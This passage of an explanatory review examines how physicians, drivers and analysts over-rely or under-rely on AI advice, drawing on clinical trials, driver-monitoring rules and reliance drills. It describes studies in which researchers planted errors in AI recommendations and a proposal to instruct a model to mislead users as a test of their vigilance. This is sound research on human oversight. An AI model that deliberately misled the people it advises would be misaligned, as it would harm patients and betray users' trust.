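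Prompting probably explains part of the gap. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case with all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 with access had previously used such a tool less than once a month or never. A physician who asked about a single symptom may have received a much worse answer than the researchers did. If so, that physician did not reject the advice that scored 92%, because they never saw it.

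The scoring also favoured long, complete answers. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for findings for and against the three diagnoses, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A model that picked the wrong disease but got everything else right could score 17 points (89%), while a physician who listed only half the findings but got everything else right would score 13 (68%). The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8.

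A follow-up with the same cases and scoring adds to the evidence for prompting. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The physicians pasted in the full case, and the system proposed diagnoses, compared them with the physician's own and criticised both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

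With this tool, physicians came close to the model's own score. But they had more experience with chatbots than Goh's physicians, and no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool's design. GPT-4 also raised scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. Goh's result therefore does not show that chatbots generally fail to help physicians.

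### Advice with deliberate errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how bad advice affects physicians' diagnoses. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had six cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

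| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on each case with bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants' scores did not fall, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each case with bad advice.

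This loss includes both harm from bad advice and the missed benefit of good advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. Suppose a physician would score 75% unaided, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. Of the 28-point gap between good and bad advice, 10 points would be missed benefit and 18 would be harm. The trial had no group without AI, so the real split is unknown.

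The errors were also far more common than a physician would expect from a system that normally does well on such cases, so following its advice could have been a sensible strategy that led to worse results in this test. Still, the physicians had been taught that chatbots make mistakes and could ignore this one, and many evidently missed errors that the researchers considered clinically significant. Because all the physicians had this training, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

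### Why a wrong answer can look right

People judge a colleague's answer partly by how it sounds. Hesitation or a misused term suggests the speaker is unsure. A language model's answer usually lacks these clues, because the model can produce well-organised text in the right medical vocabulary even when its conclusion is wrong. Samu and colleagues use the term "fluency trap" for explanations that increase trust without improving decisions.

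A chatbot can even support a wrong diagnosis with an argument in which every sentence is true. For example, it may argue for pneumonia because the patient has a fever, cough and chest pain, but a blood clot in the lung can cause the same symptoms. The mistake may be an omission, such as a swollen leg that points to a clot, and to notice it the physician has to return to the patient's record and think the case through again. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The false report about the Chinese ship was similarly hard to question because it had the format of ordinary intelligence.

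Neither Goh's nor Qazi's trial compared fluently and clumsily worded versions of the same wrong advice, so an effect of fluency on physicians is plausible but unproven.

Explanations do not reliably solve this problem, as several experiments described earlier showed. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and image-based explanations did not reliably prevent this. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows which area a model relied on, but not whether it interpreted that area sensibly.

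Written reasoning can give a physician more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with GPT-4's output in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when given a list of possible diagnoses. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the image, whereas a list mainly offers alternatives. GPT-4 made frequent errors on these cases, so the radiologists had good reason to check its output.

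A warning about the individual answer can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the model's six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

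That result may be too favourable. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar material may make it too, which would leave the light green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it cannot show which helped.

Outside medicine, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that stating a model's confidence can backfire. They had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model. People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. This benefit disappeared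 as people improved with practice.

Sources may therefore work best without a conclusion attached, because readers then have to draw their own. It is unclear whether this holds for physicians, who know far more about their subject than Jain's participants did about theirs but may have no time to read the sources.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship treat most patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda changed its AI tool after disappointing results with the first version, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

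The second version, AI Consult, has GPT-4o check the record whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell signals advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can keep the original decision.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to a tool built on GPT-4o, and the study compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without. Patients whose clinicians had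 the tool were not reliably more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse the results.

AI Consult also ran invisibly for the clinicians without access, so Penda could measure reliance unusually well. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the problems unresolved only slightly less often than those who could not. Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally sound, so this was mostly under-reliance. Managers then coached clinicians and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell, and the tool's benefit grew. But making this rate a target also rewards clinicians for following incorrect alerts.

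*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, which used no extra incentives. The trial compared 52 clinical officers who had AI Consult with 51 who did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

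An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in at most 232 of these and followed unsafe advice in at most 42. In most of the rest, they probably followed good advice only in part. Under-reliance was therefore much more common than over-reliance, at least for red alerts.

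In Michigan Public (2026), a Penda clinician says AI Consult prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A 14-day measure of treatment failure could easily miss a benefit like that, though a single success cannot show how often the tool helps.

### Better notes or better care?

Korom's raters saw only the written record, and a study in Kano, Nigeria, gives reason to doubt that better notes always mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

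The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback had improved care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

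Academic doctors also reviewed the notes of 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected mainly because the physicians saw serious problems or large changes in their plans. The share of plans in which the academics found errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients saw a fall of only four points, which could be due to chance. The academics may have better understood the long-term benefits of treatment, especially for high blood pressure. Or the model may have made the notes more complete without making them fit the patient better, which could also explain part of Korom's reduction in errors.

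The model in Kano also had only what the health worker had written down. Its feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

### Who should answer first?

The three ways of ordering the advice carry different risks:

| Order | Risk of over-reliance | Risk of under-reliance | Evidence |
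|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The physician accepts the AI's answer and stops looking | Low if the physician reads the advice with an open mind | Everett and colleagues: average score of 85% |
| Physician first | The physician gives up a right answer | The physician defends a wrong first answer | Everett and colleagues: average score rose from 75% to 82% |
| AI only when it finds a possible error | The physician treats silence as approval | The physician dismisses the alert | Agweyu and colleagues: clinicians ignored 23% of red alerts completely |

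A physician who answers before seeing the AI's advice at least has an opinion to compare with it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the advice, and fell in 12. In 61 cases the physician already had full marks, so scores rose in 61% of the 85 cases where they could. Some of the improvement may have come simply from taking a second look at the case.

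Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine percentage points higher on these decisions, though the overall scores did not differ reliably. This does not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer, because the model did well on these cases and accepting its answer usually helped. The same habit could lead to mistakes when the AI's advice contains deliberate errors, as in Qazi's study. The radiology experiment with altered recommendations, described earlier, found only a small advantage for forming an opinion first.

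When the physician answers first, that answer can also bias the AI's second opinion. Everett's system received the physician's answer with the case, though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering that answer. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears, much as it was when Patriot batteries confirmed one another's false tracks. A simple remedy would be to have the model give its answer before it receives the physician's.

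Interrupting clinicians only when the model finds a possible error saves time and may reduce alert fatigue. But a green tick can reassure a clinician about a mistake that the model also missed. Reviewing the red alerts, as Agweyu's panel did, cannot reveal these omission errors. Reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of visits in which the model raised no concern.

### When the model is usually right

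The more accurate the model, the more selective a physician must be in overruling it. Suppose a physician is right in 75% of cases and a model in 92%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 230 and only the physician in 60. If the physician correctly overrules the model in half of those 60 cases, they can wrongly overrule it in at most 30 of the 230 (13%) before their review does more harm than good. If the model is right in 98% of cases, the numbers become 245 and 15, and the limit falls to about 3%.

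Everett's physicians and Kano's health workers were not that selective. The physicians scored no higher than the AI alone, and the health workers could hardly tell helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones. Where a model is better and review adds nothing, there is a reasonable case for letting it decide alone, which could free the physician's time for other patients.

Dividing cases between people and AI may work better than giving them all to one or the other. Jain and colleagues accepted their fact-checking model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. On those sentences, people were right 71% of the time and the model 61%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the model had found. Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar division for chest X-rays.

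Under such a system, nobody checks the model's confident mistakes. Jain's figures imply that about 205 errors remained without the extra evidence, about 125 of them in sentences no person had reviewed. Physicians could audit a random sample of the cases where the model is confident. They would also need enough practice to stay competent, given the possible loss of skill in colonoscopy.

A more basic objection is that the evidence for "usually better" comes from written cases. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts. The Kano study, in which a health worker had to question and examine the patient first, found no such advantage for the model's advice. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that medicine needs AI as a partner to clinicians, not an independent doctor.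 The Kano study supports the article's concern about the gap between what models can do and how much they help patients, but also shows that a partnership can fail to improve care.

Whether a model decides alone should therefore depend on the task. A model might be fit to decide alone on repeat prescriptions long before it can handle a new patient with chest pain. To test a model on a task, researchers could carry out its decisions unchanged for some patients, let physicians overrule them for others, and compare the two groups' health. They could start with decisions that are easy to reverse.

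## Behavioural monitoring with driver cameras, usage logs and planted errors

Most experiments on reliance last a few hours. Carmakers, hospitals and armed forces need to know how people use a system over months, and they can usually observe only people's behaviour. Behaviour can show that someone is not checking a system, since a driver looking at a phone cannot be watching the road. It is weaker evidence that someone is checking, because people can perform the checks without thinking about them.

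### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

Monitoring of this kind is most widespread in cars. The older method, used in Walter Huang's Tesla, senses the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. It may wrongly warn a driver who is resting a hand lightly on the wheel, and in some cars a weight attached to the wheel is enough to prevent a warning, according to Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

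Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and times how long the driver looks away from the road. Engineers call it an "owl" movement when the driver turns their head to glance at something, and a "lizard" movement when mainly the eyes move. A system that tracked only the head would miss a driver reading a phone on their lap while still facing the windscreen.

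Under the older UN rules, Mütze explains, a car could steer for up to a minute with nobody holding the wheel, or two kilometres at 120 km/h. UN Regulation No 171, published on EUR-Lex, requires partial automation approved under it to check both hands and eyes. If a driver keeps looking away, the car must respond within these limits:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
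|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell the driver to look at the road | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Give a stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 267 metres |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed | 433 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 metres |

If this happens more than once in a trip, the driver must lose access to the system until the next trip. Mütze considers the first limit too long, because research has linked glances of over two seconds with at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances, but drivers would also get more warnings they consider needless.

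In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Cars that allow this depend much more on a camera to monitor the driver. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring that came with the change but worried that hands-free systems might come too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

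### How well the safeguards work

The UN rules do not apply in the United States, where the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates safeguards to encourage carmakers to improve them. Its engineers cover the camera, look down, take their hands off the wheel or hold a foam block the size of a phone, and record what the car does. The car should give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, add a third or start slowing down within 20, and in any case start slowing down within 35.

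IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of the first 14 systems rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best, Lexus Teammate, sounded an alert four seconds after the test driver looked away and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Three systems took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings. The Tesla software tested predated the December 2023 recall.

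IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gave Ford's two systems the highest scores for driver monitoring but rated both poor overall. Yet Ford's camera system had classified the distracted driver in the San Antonio crash as attentive. A camera can pass most tests in a standard set and still miss the kind of glance that precedes a crash.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers also learn which behaviour satisfies a monitoring system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car monitored drivers only through its steering-wheel sensor. In just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them.

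Drivers usually responded to a warning within three seconds by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how to stop the alerts, but around the time of each one they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. The longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert. The escalation figures alone could therefore wrongly suggest that drivers had become more attentive.

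The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot. But a companion study of 29 people driving a Volvo also found more distraction with partial automation than without it. Two of its three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which included only people who drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

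IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier Volvo study, drivers who were used to partial automation were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually. That figure exaggerates the change in attention, because few people let go of the wheel when the car isn't steering itself. The rise in phone use and eating is better evidence, since drivers can do both in any car.

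### European requirements in 2026

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have had to include a distraction warning, whether or not they have partial automation, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The technical annexes to the Commission's 2023 regulation require a warning when the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. The driver can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

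Under these limits, a car can travel farther before it must warn the driver at 49 km/h (82 metres) than at 50 km/h (49 metres). Mütze objects that the slower speeds are typical of streets with cyclists and children. He also says that the rules cover only looking at the lap or feet, not the dashboard, where many drivers mount their phones. This is slightly overstated, because the official tests do include the infotainment screen, though only if it is low enough to fall within the monitored area.

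Euro NCAP's safety ratings are voluntary but influence buyers. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards cars up to 25 points for monitoring drivers. The monitoring covers phone use, sleep, drunkenness, single glances away from the road of three to four seconds, and repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds in any 30.

The rule on repeated glances covers distraction that a limit on single glances can miss. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then up for half a second spends 83% of the time looking at the phone, but may never trigger the EU's 3.5-second warning. Under Euro NCAP's definition, these glances add up to a distraction after about 11.5 seconds.

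Euro NCAP also rewards cars whose collision warning or emergency braking reacts at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 100 km/h, a car travels about six metres in that time. Drivers cannot avoid this adjustment by learning to silence a reminder, and attentive drivers do not have to put up with earlier alarms.

### Do driver cameras prevent crashes?

There is little direct evidence that driver cameras prevent crashes. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* reports that distraction and drowsiness together contributed to about 40% of the crashes in an Australian study of people who were hospitalised. If cameras prevented a quarter of such crashes, the total would fall by 10%. But Monash's researchers estimated the likely benefits of cameras rather than measuring them.

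Samsara, which sells cameras to commercial fleets, says crash rates fell by 73% over 30 months in fleets that used its cameras, alerts and driver coaching (FreightWaves, *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report*). That was nearly double the improvement in fleets overall, so crash rates were evidently also falling without the full package. Fleets that buy all three may also be unusually committed to safety, and the figure doesn't show how much of the fall came from the cameras and how much from the coaching. *Driver Monitoring Tech Won't Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that Greyhound, the American bus company, had monitoring tools before a fatal crash involving a tired driver, but lacked the policies and oversight to act on their data.

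The EU requirement alone will not show whether driver cameras help, because better emergency braking became compulsory on the same day. Comparing otherwise identical cars with and without cameras would be more informative. It would also matter whether any benefit lasts once drivers learn what triggers the warnings.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Driver cameras and wheel sensors can miss over-reliance, because a driver can watch the road with both hands on the wheel and still not react to a danger. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers concluded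 that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

Experiments have found that drivers doing a demanding mental task often stare more at the centre of the road, so a simple gaze measure may rate them as more attentive. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) describes a simulator study of 29 drivers that examined gaze signs of mental distraction in different traffic and with adaptive cruise control available. Traffic and automation can also change where people look, which makes mental distraction hard to identify from gaze. The European Commission's regulation of 13 July 2023 covers only long visual distraction and leaves other kinds to rules due by July 2027.

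### What usage logs can and cannot show

Doctors and intelligence analysts usually work at a screen, so software can log how often they accept its advice, how long they take and what evidence they open. The agreement rate is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, accepts the adviser's answer in 980 and rejects it in 20, for an agreement rate of 98%. What this means depends on how often the adviser was wrong:

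| Adviser's wrong answers | Wrong answers the reviewer accepted | Right answers the reviewer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 |
| 20 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| 100 | 80 to 100 | 0 to 20 |

Suppose a reviewer rejects 20 of an adviser's 1,000 answers, an agreement rate of 98%. If the adviser made one error, nearly all the rejections were mistakes and the reviewer under-relied on it. If it made 100, the reviewer accepted at least 80 wrong answers. If it made 20, the reviewer may have caught all of them or none. Someone who rejected one answer in 50 at random would have the same agreement rate. As with override rates for sepsis alerts, the agreement rate is of little use unless the hospital knows which answers were wrong.

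The time a reviewer takes to approve a report is better evidence of neglect than of care. A reviewer who approves a 600-word report after ten seconds has not read it properly, but one who takes five minutes may have been on the phone. Experienced radiologists can be quick without being careless, so it makes more sense to compare each reviewer's times across cases than to compare reviewers with each other. If a reviewer takes no longer over wrong advice than over right advice, they may not be noticing the difference.

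Records of which evidence a person opened have the same limitation. They can show that an analyst never checked the satellite image, but an analyst who opened it may have only glanced at it. If managers set a target for opening images, analysts can click on them without looking, much as Tesla drivers nudged the wheel.

When the adviser writes text, a person's edits can also show whether they checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which an AI assistant's material contained false content and researchers recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text. Correcting a false sentence is better evidence of checking than time spent on the page, but changing a sentence's style is not.

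### Tracking radiologists' eyes

Eye tracking can show why a radiologist missed something. In 1978 Harold Kundel and colleagues studied missed lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. In about 30% of cases the radiologist had never looked at the nodule. In about 25% they had looked too briefly to recognise it, and in about 45% they had looked at it for some time but not reported it.

These errors need different remedies. If radiologists stop searching because the AI has marked nothing, they may need a reminder to search the whole image. If they study a nodule and then accept the AI's classification of it as harmless, more searching will not help.

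In a 2012 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 47 people without medical training looked for targets in noisy images. Those with software that marked most of the targets examined less of each image. When the marks showed where a target might be, people also missed more of the unmarked targets. The British mammogram readers described earlier also looked slightly less at cancers their AI tool had missed.

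But radiologists, like drivers, can look without noticing. In another study, from 2013, Drew's team put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists, 20 did not report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Eye tracking is therefore better at finding the parts of an image that a radiologist didn't look at than at confirming that they checked the rest properly.

### Planted errors

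Planting errors tests what people notice, not just where they look. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they spot a threat, then see a message showing whether it was planted. They also get a message if they miss a planted image.

Planted images can also help people stay alert to rare dangers. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. But a test that makes threats more common may overestimate how well screeners perform when no images are planted.

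In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's advice and checks whether the user catches it. The organisation can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In their example, a model that usually recognised a hole in the heart from an abnormal heart sound instead argued for a narrowed heart valve. Users who miss mistakes get a warning, then training if they keep missing them.

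Drills with planted errors could help estimate how many of the adviser's errors reviewers miss, which usage logs don't show. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of planted errors, and 15 of the 20 answers they rejected in the earlier example prove to be real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the adviser made about 20 errors and reviewers missed about five. This estimate depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. Errors written by a model told to be as convincing as possible may be harder to spot, and crude edits may be easier. Planting mistakes the adviser has made before would help match the difficulty.

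People who distrust everything score well on a drill that contains only wrong advice, so organisations should also measure how often users reject advice known to be right. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could cause under-reliance and suggest explaining each drill's purpose to users afterwards.

One proposed trial would randomly assign at least 150 medical students to work without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. The proposal includes no trial results. The drills are partly modelled on phishing simulations, which test people with fake scam emails, and evidence from those simulations is a reason for caution. Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the usual training after a failed test did not make people more resistant, and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails.

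### The danger of drills in live work

Hunter and colleagues give a fairly safe example from medicine. An AI system drafts replies to patients, and one draft in 1,000 contains a planted mistake. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the software blocks it. Doctors can suspend these drills when a message is urgent.

Planting a wrong diagnosis during a consultation is riskier, because the doctor may act on it before software can block the action. Even a doctor who catches the mistake loses time. Testing doctors on past cases with known outcomes would measure much the same skill without endangering anyone, although people are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

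For military command and nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills and recommend long training sessions that imitate the boredom of real duty. Live drills could also make a crew hesitate over a real missile if they suspected a drill. Patriot trainees already practise on incidents like those of 2003, but unannounced errors in long, otherwise uneventful exercises would be a harder test.

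### Discipline and privacy

Results from drills are too imprecise to justify punishing individuals. If one in 1,000 AI-drafted emails contained a planted error, a doctor who sent 50 a day for 240 days would face about 12 planted errors a year. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 doctors, 900 catch 80% of errors on average and 100 catch only half. If a hospital flags everyone who misses at least five of the 12, it will flag about 81 of the weaker doctors and 65 of the careful ones. Nearly half of those flagged would be careful doctors who were unlucky. The same data would give a reliable average for the whole group and could show whether a new version of the software had made doctors less careful.

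Disciplining staff can also make the data worse. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff anxious or drive them to use unmonitored AI tools from the internet. Doctors who fear a penalty may also reject good advice just to be safe, or open files they do not read.

Privacy depends largely on who keeps the data. The EU's distraction warnings must work without identifying the driver, and may continuously record and keep only the data they need. The camera is still the most contentious of the new EU requirements, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*. Many drivers seem to accept monitoring they control. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten owners with a camera that detects distraction and drowsiness said they used it most or all of the time.

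Employees often have less choice about being recorded. Carrier Atlas reports that American trucking companies increasingly install cameras facing both the road and the driver to defend themselves in court. The footage can also clear a driver of blame, but drivers have reason to worry that their employer can search it for other faults.

Aviation has a partial solution. US airlines analyse data from routine flights to find unsafe habits, and the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use data from approved programmes to penalise pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A hospital could similarly show each doctor their own results and give managers only the department's average.

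## Brain monitoring and the drone-team experiments

Cameras and usage logs cannot show whether a person took in what was in front of them. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, might provide some of that information. A passive brain-computer interface is a system that infers a person's mental state from such signals without the person trying to control anything.

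### Signals of conflict, error and disengagement

EEG detects changes in brain activity within milliseconds but shows only roughly where they occur, because each electrode picks up the combined activity of many brain cells through the skull. Researchers measure either the strength of rhythms at different frequencies or the average response to a repeated event, such as pressing the wrong button. Averaging over many repetitions cancels out activity unrelated to the event.

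| Signal | When it appears | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal theta (4–8 Hz) | Grows stronger when information conflicts and a decision takes effort | Showing that someone is weighing advice against their own view |
| Error-related negativity | A dip in voltage over the front of the head within about 100 milliseconds of one's own mistake | Showing that the brain has registered an error |
| Posterior alpha (8–13 Hz) | Grows stronger at the back of the head when a person pays less attention to what they see | Showing that someone has stopped checking |

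None of these signals is specific to over-reliance. Theta also rises when a task is hard, and alpha rises when people close their eyes. Someone who accepts wrong advice in good faith may feel no conflict and notice no mistake, so their brain activity could look much like that of someone accepting correct advice.

### The drone task

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested whether EEG could protect a team from an AI system's mistakes. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the study and employs one of its seven authors.

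Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset and a cap with 32 electrodes. They saw the view from a drone flying over open country, and had to classify 50 objects, 20 of them targets, in each of six eight-minute blocks. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew that the AI made mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Half the blocks simulated night, which made the objects harder to identify.

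Participants worked alone. Baker and colleagues later combined their answers into every possible team of two, four, six or eight people, including 24,310 teams of eight. Each team's decision depended on a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here *v* is +1 if member *i* votes "target" and −1 if they vote "non-target", and *w* is the weight of that vote. The team's answer is "target" if the sum is positive. In a majority vote every weight is 1, and in a confidence-weighted vote each weight is the member's own confidence rating. In the EEG-only version, each vote is the output of a classifier trained on that member's brain signals, and the weight is the classifier's certainty. A hybrid version gives half the weight to the member's answer and half to the classifier's.

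### What the EEG added

When the AI's cue was wrong in the night blocks, a majority vote of eight team members was right only 42.6% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 54.4%, and the EEG-only vote reached 68.3%. The best individual in each team averaged 82.6%, although a real team would not know in advance who that was. Larger teams did no better by majority vote (46.5% with two members), because the same wrong cue misled many members.

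A real team also does not know when the cue is wrong, so a safeguard has to work across all cases. The published scores imply that the AI was wrong about 17% of the time. For 1,000 objects, teams of eight would then get the following numbers right:

| Method | AI right (829 objects) | AI wrong (171 objects) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 829 | 0 | 829 |
| Majority vote | 821 | 73 | 894 |
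| Confidence-weighted vote | 818 | 93 | 911 |
| EEG-only vote | 797 | 117 | 914 |
| Confidence and EEG combined | 825 | 108 | 933 |

The EEG-only vote gets 44 more right answers than a majority vote when the AI is wrong, but 24 fewer when the AI is right. Its total is only three higher than that of a vote weighted by how confident team members say they are, which requires no electrodes. The combined method is more interesting because it gets 22 more right answers than the confidence-weighted vote.

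These gains rest on few observations. Each person saw about 150 objects at night, and the AI was wrong on only about 26 of them, so the EEG-only vote's 25.7-point advantage over the majority amounts to about seven of those objects. Baker and colleagues report very high statistical significance (t = 244.7) because they ran the test on the simulated outcomes. Their 11.7 million team decisions come from about 5,100 button presses by 17 people. Each person belongs to nearly half of the teams of eight, so the teams largely repeat the same data. A sound test would estimate how much the result might change with a different set of 17 people and 26 objects.

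### Could the classifier have read the cue's colour?

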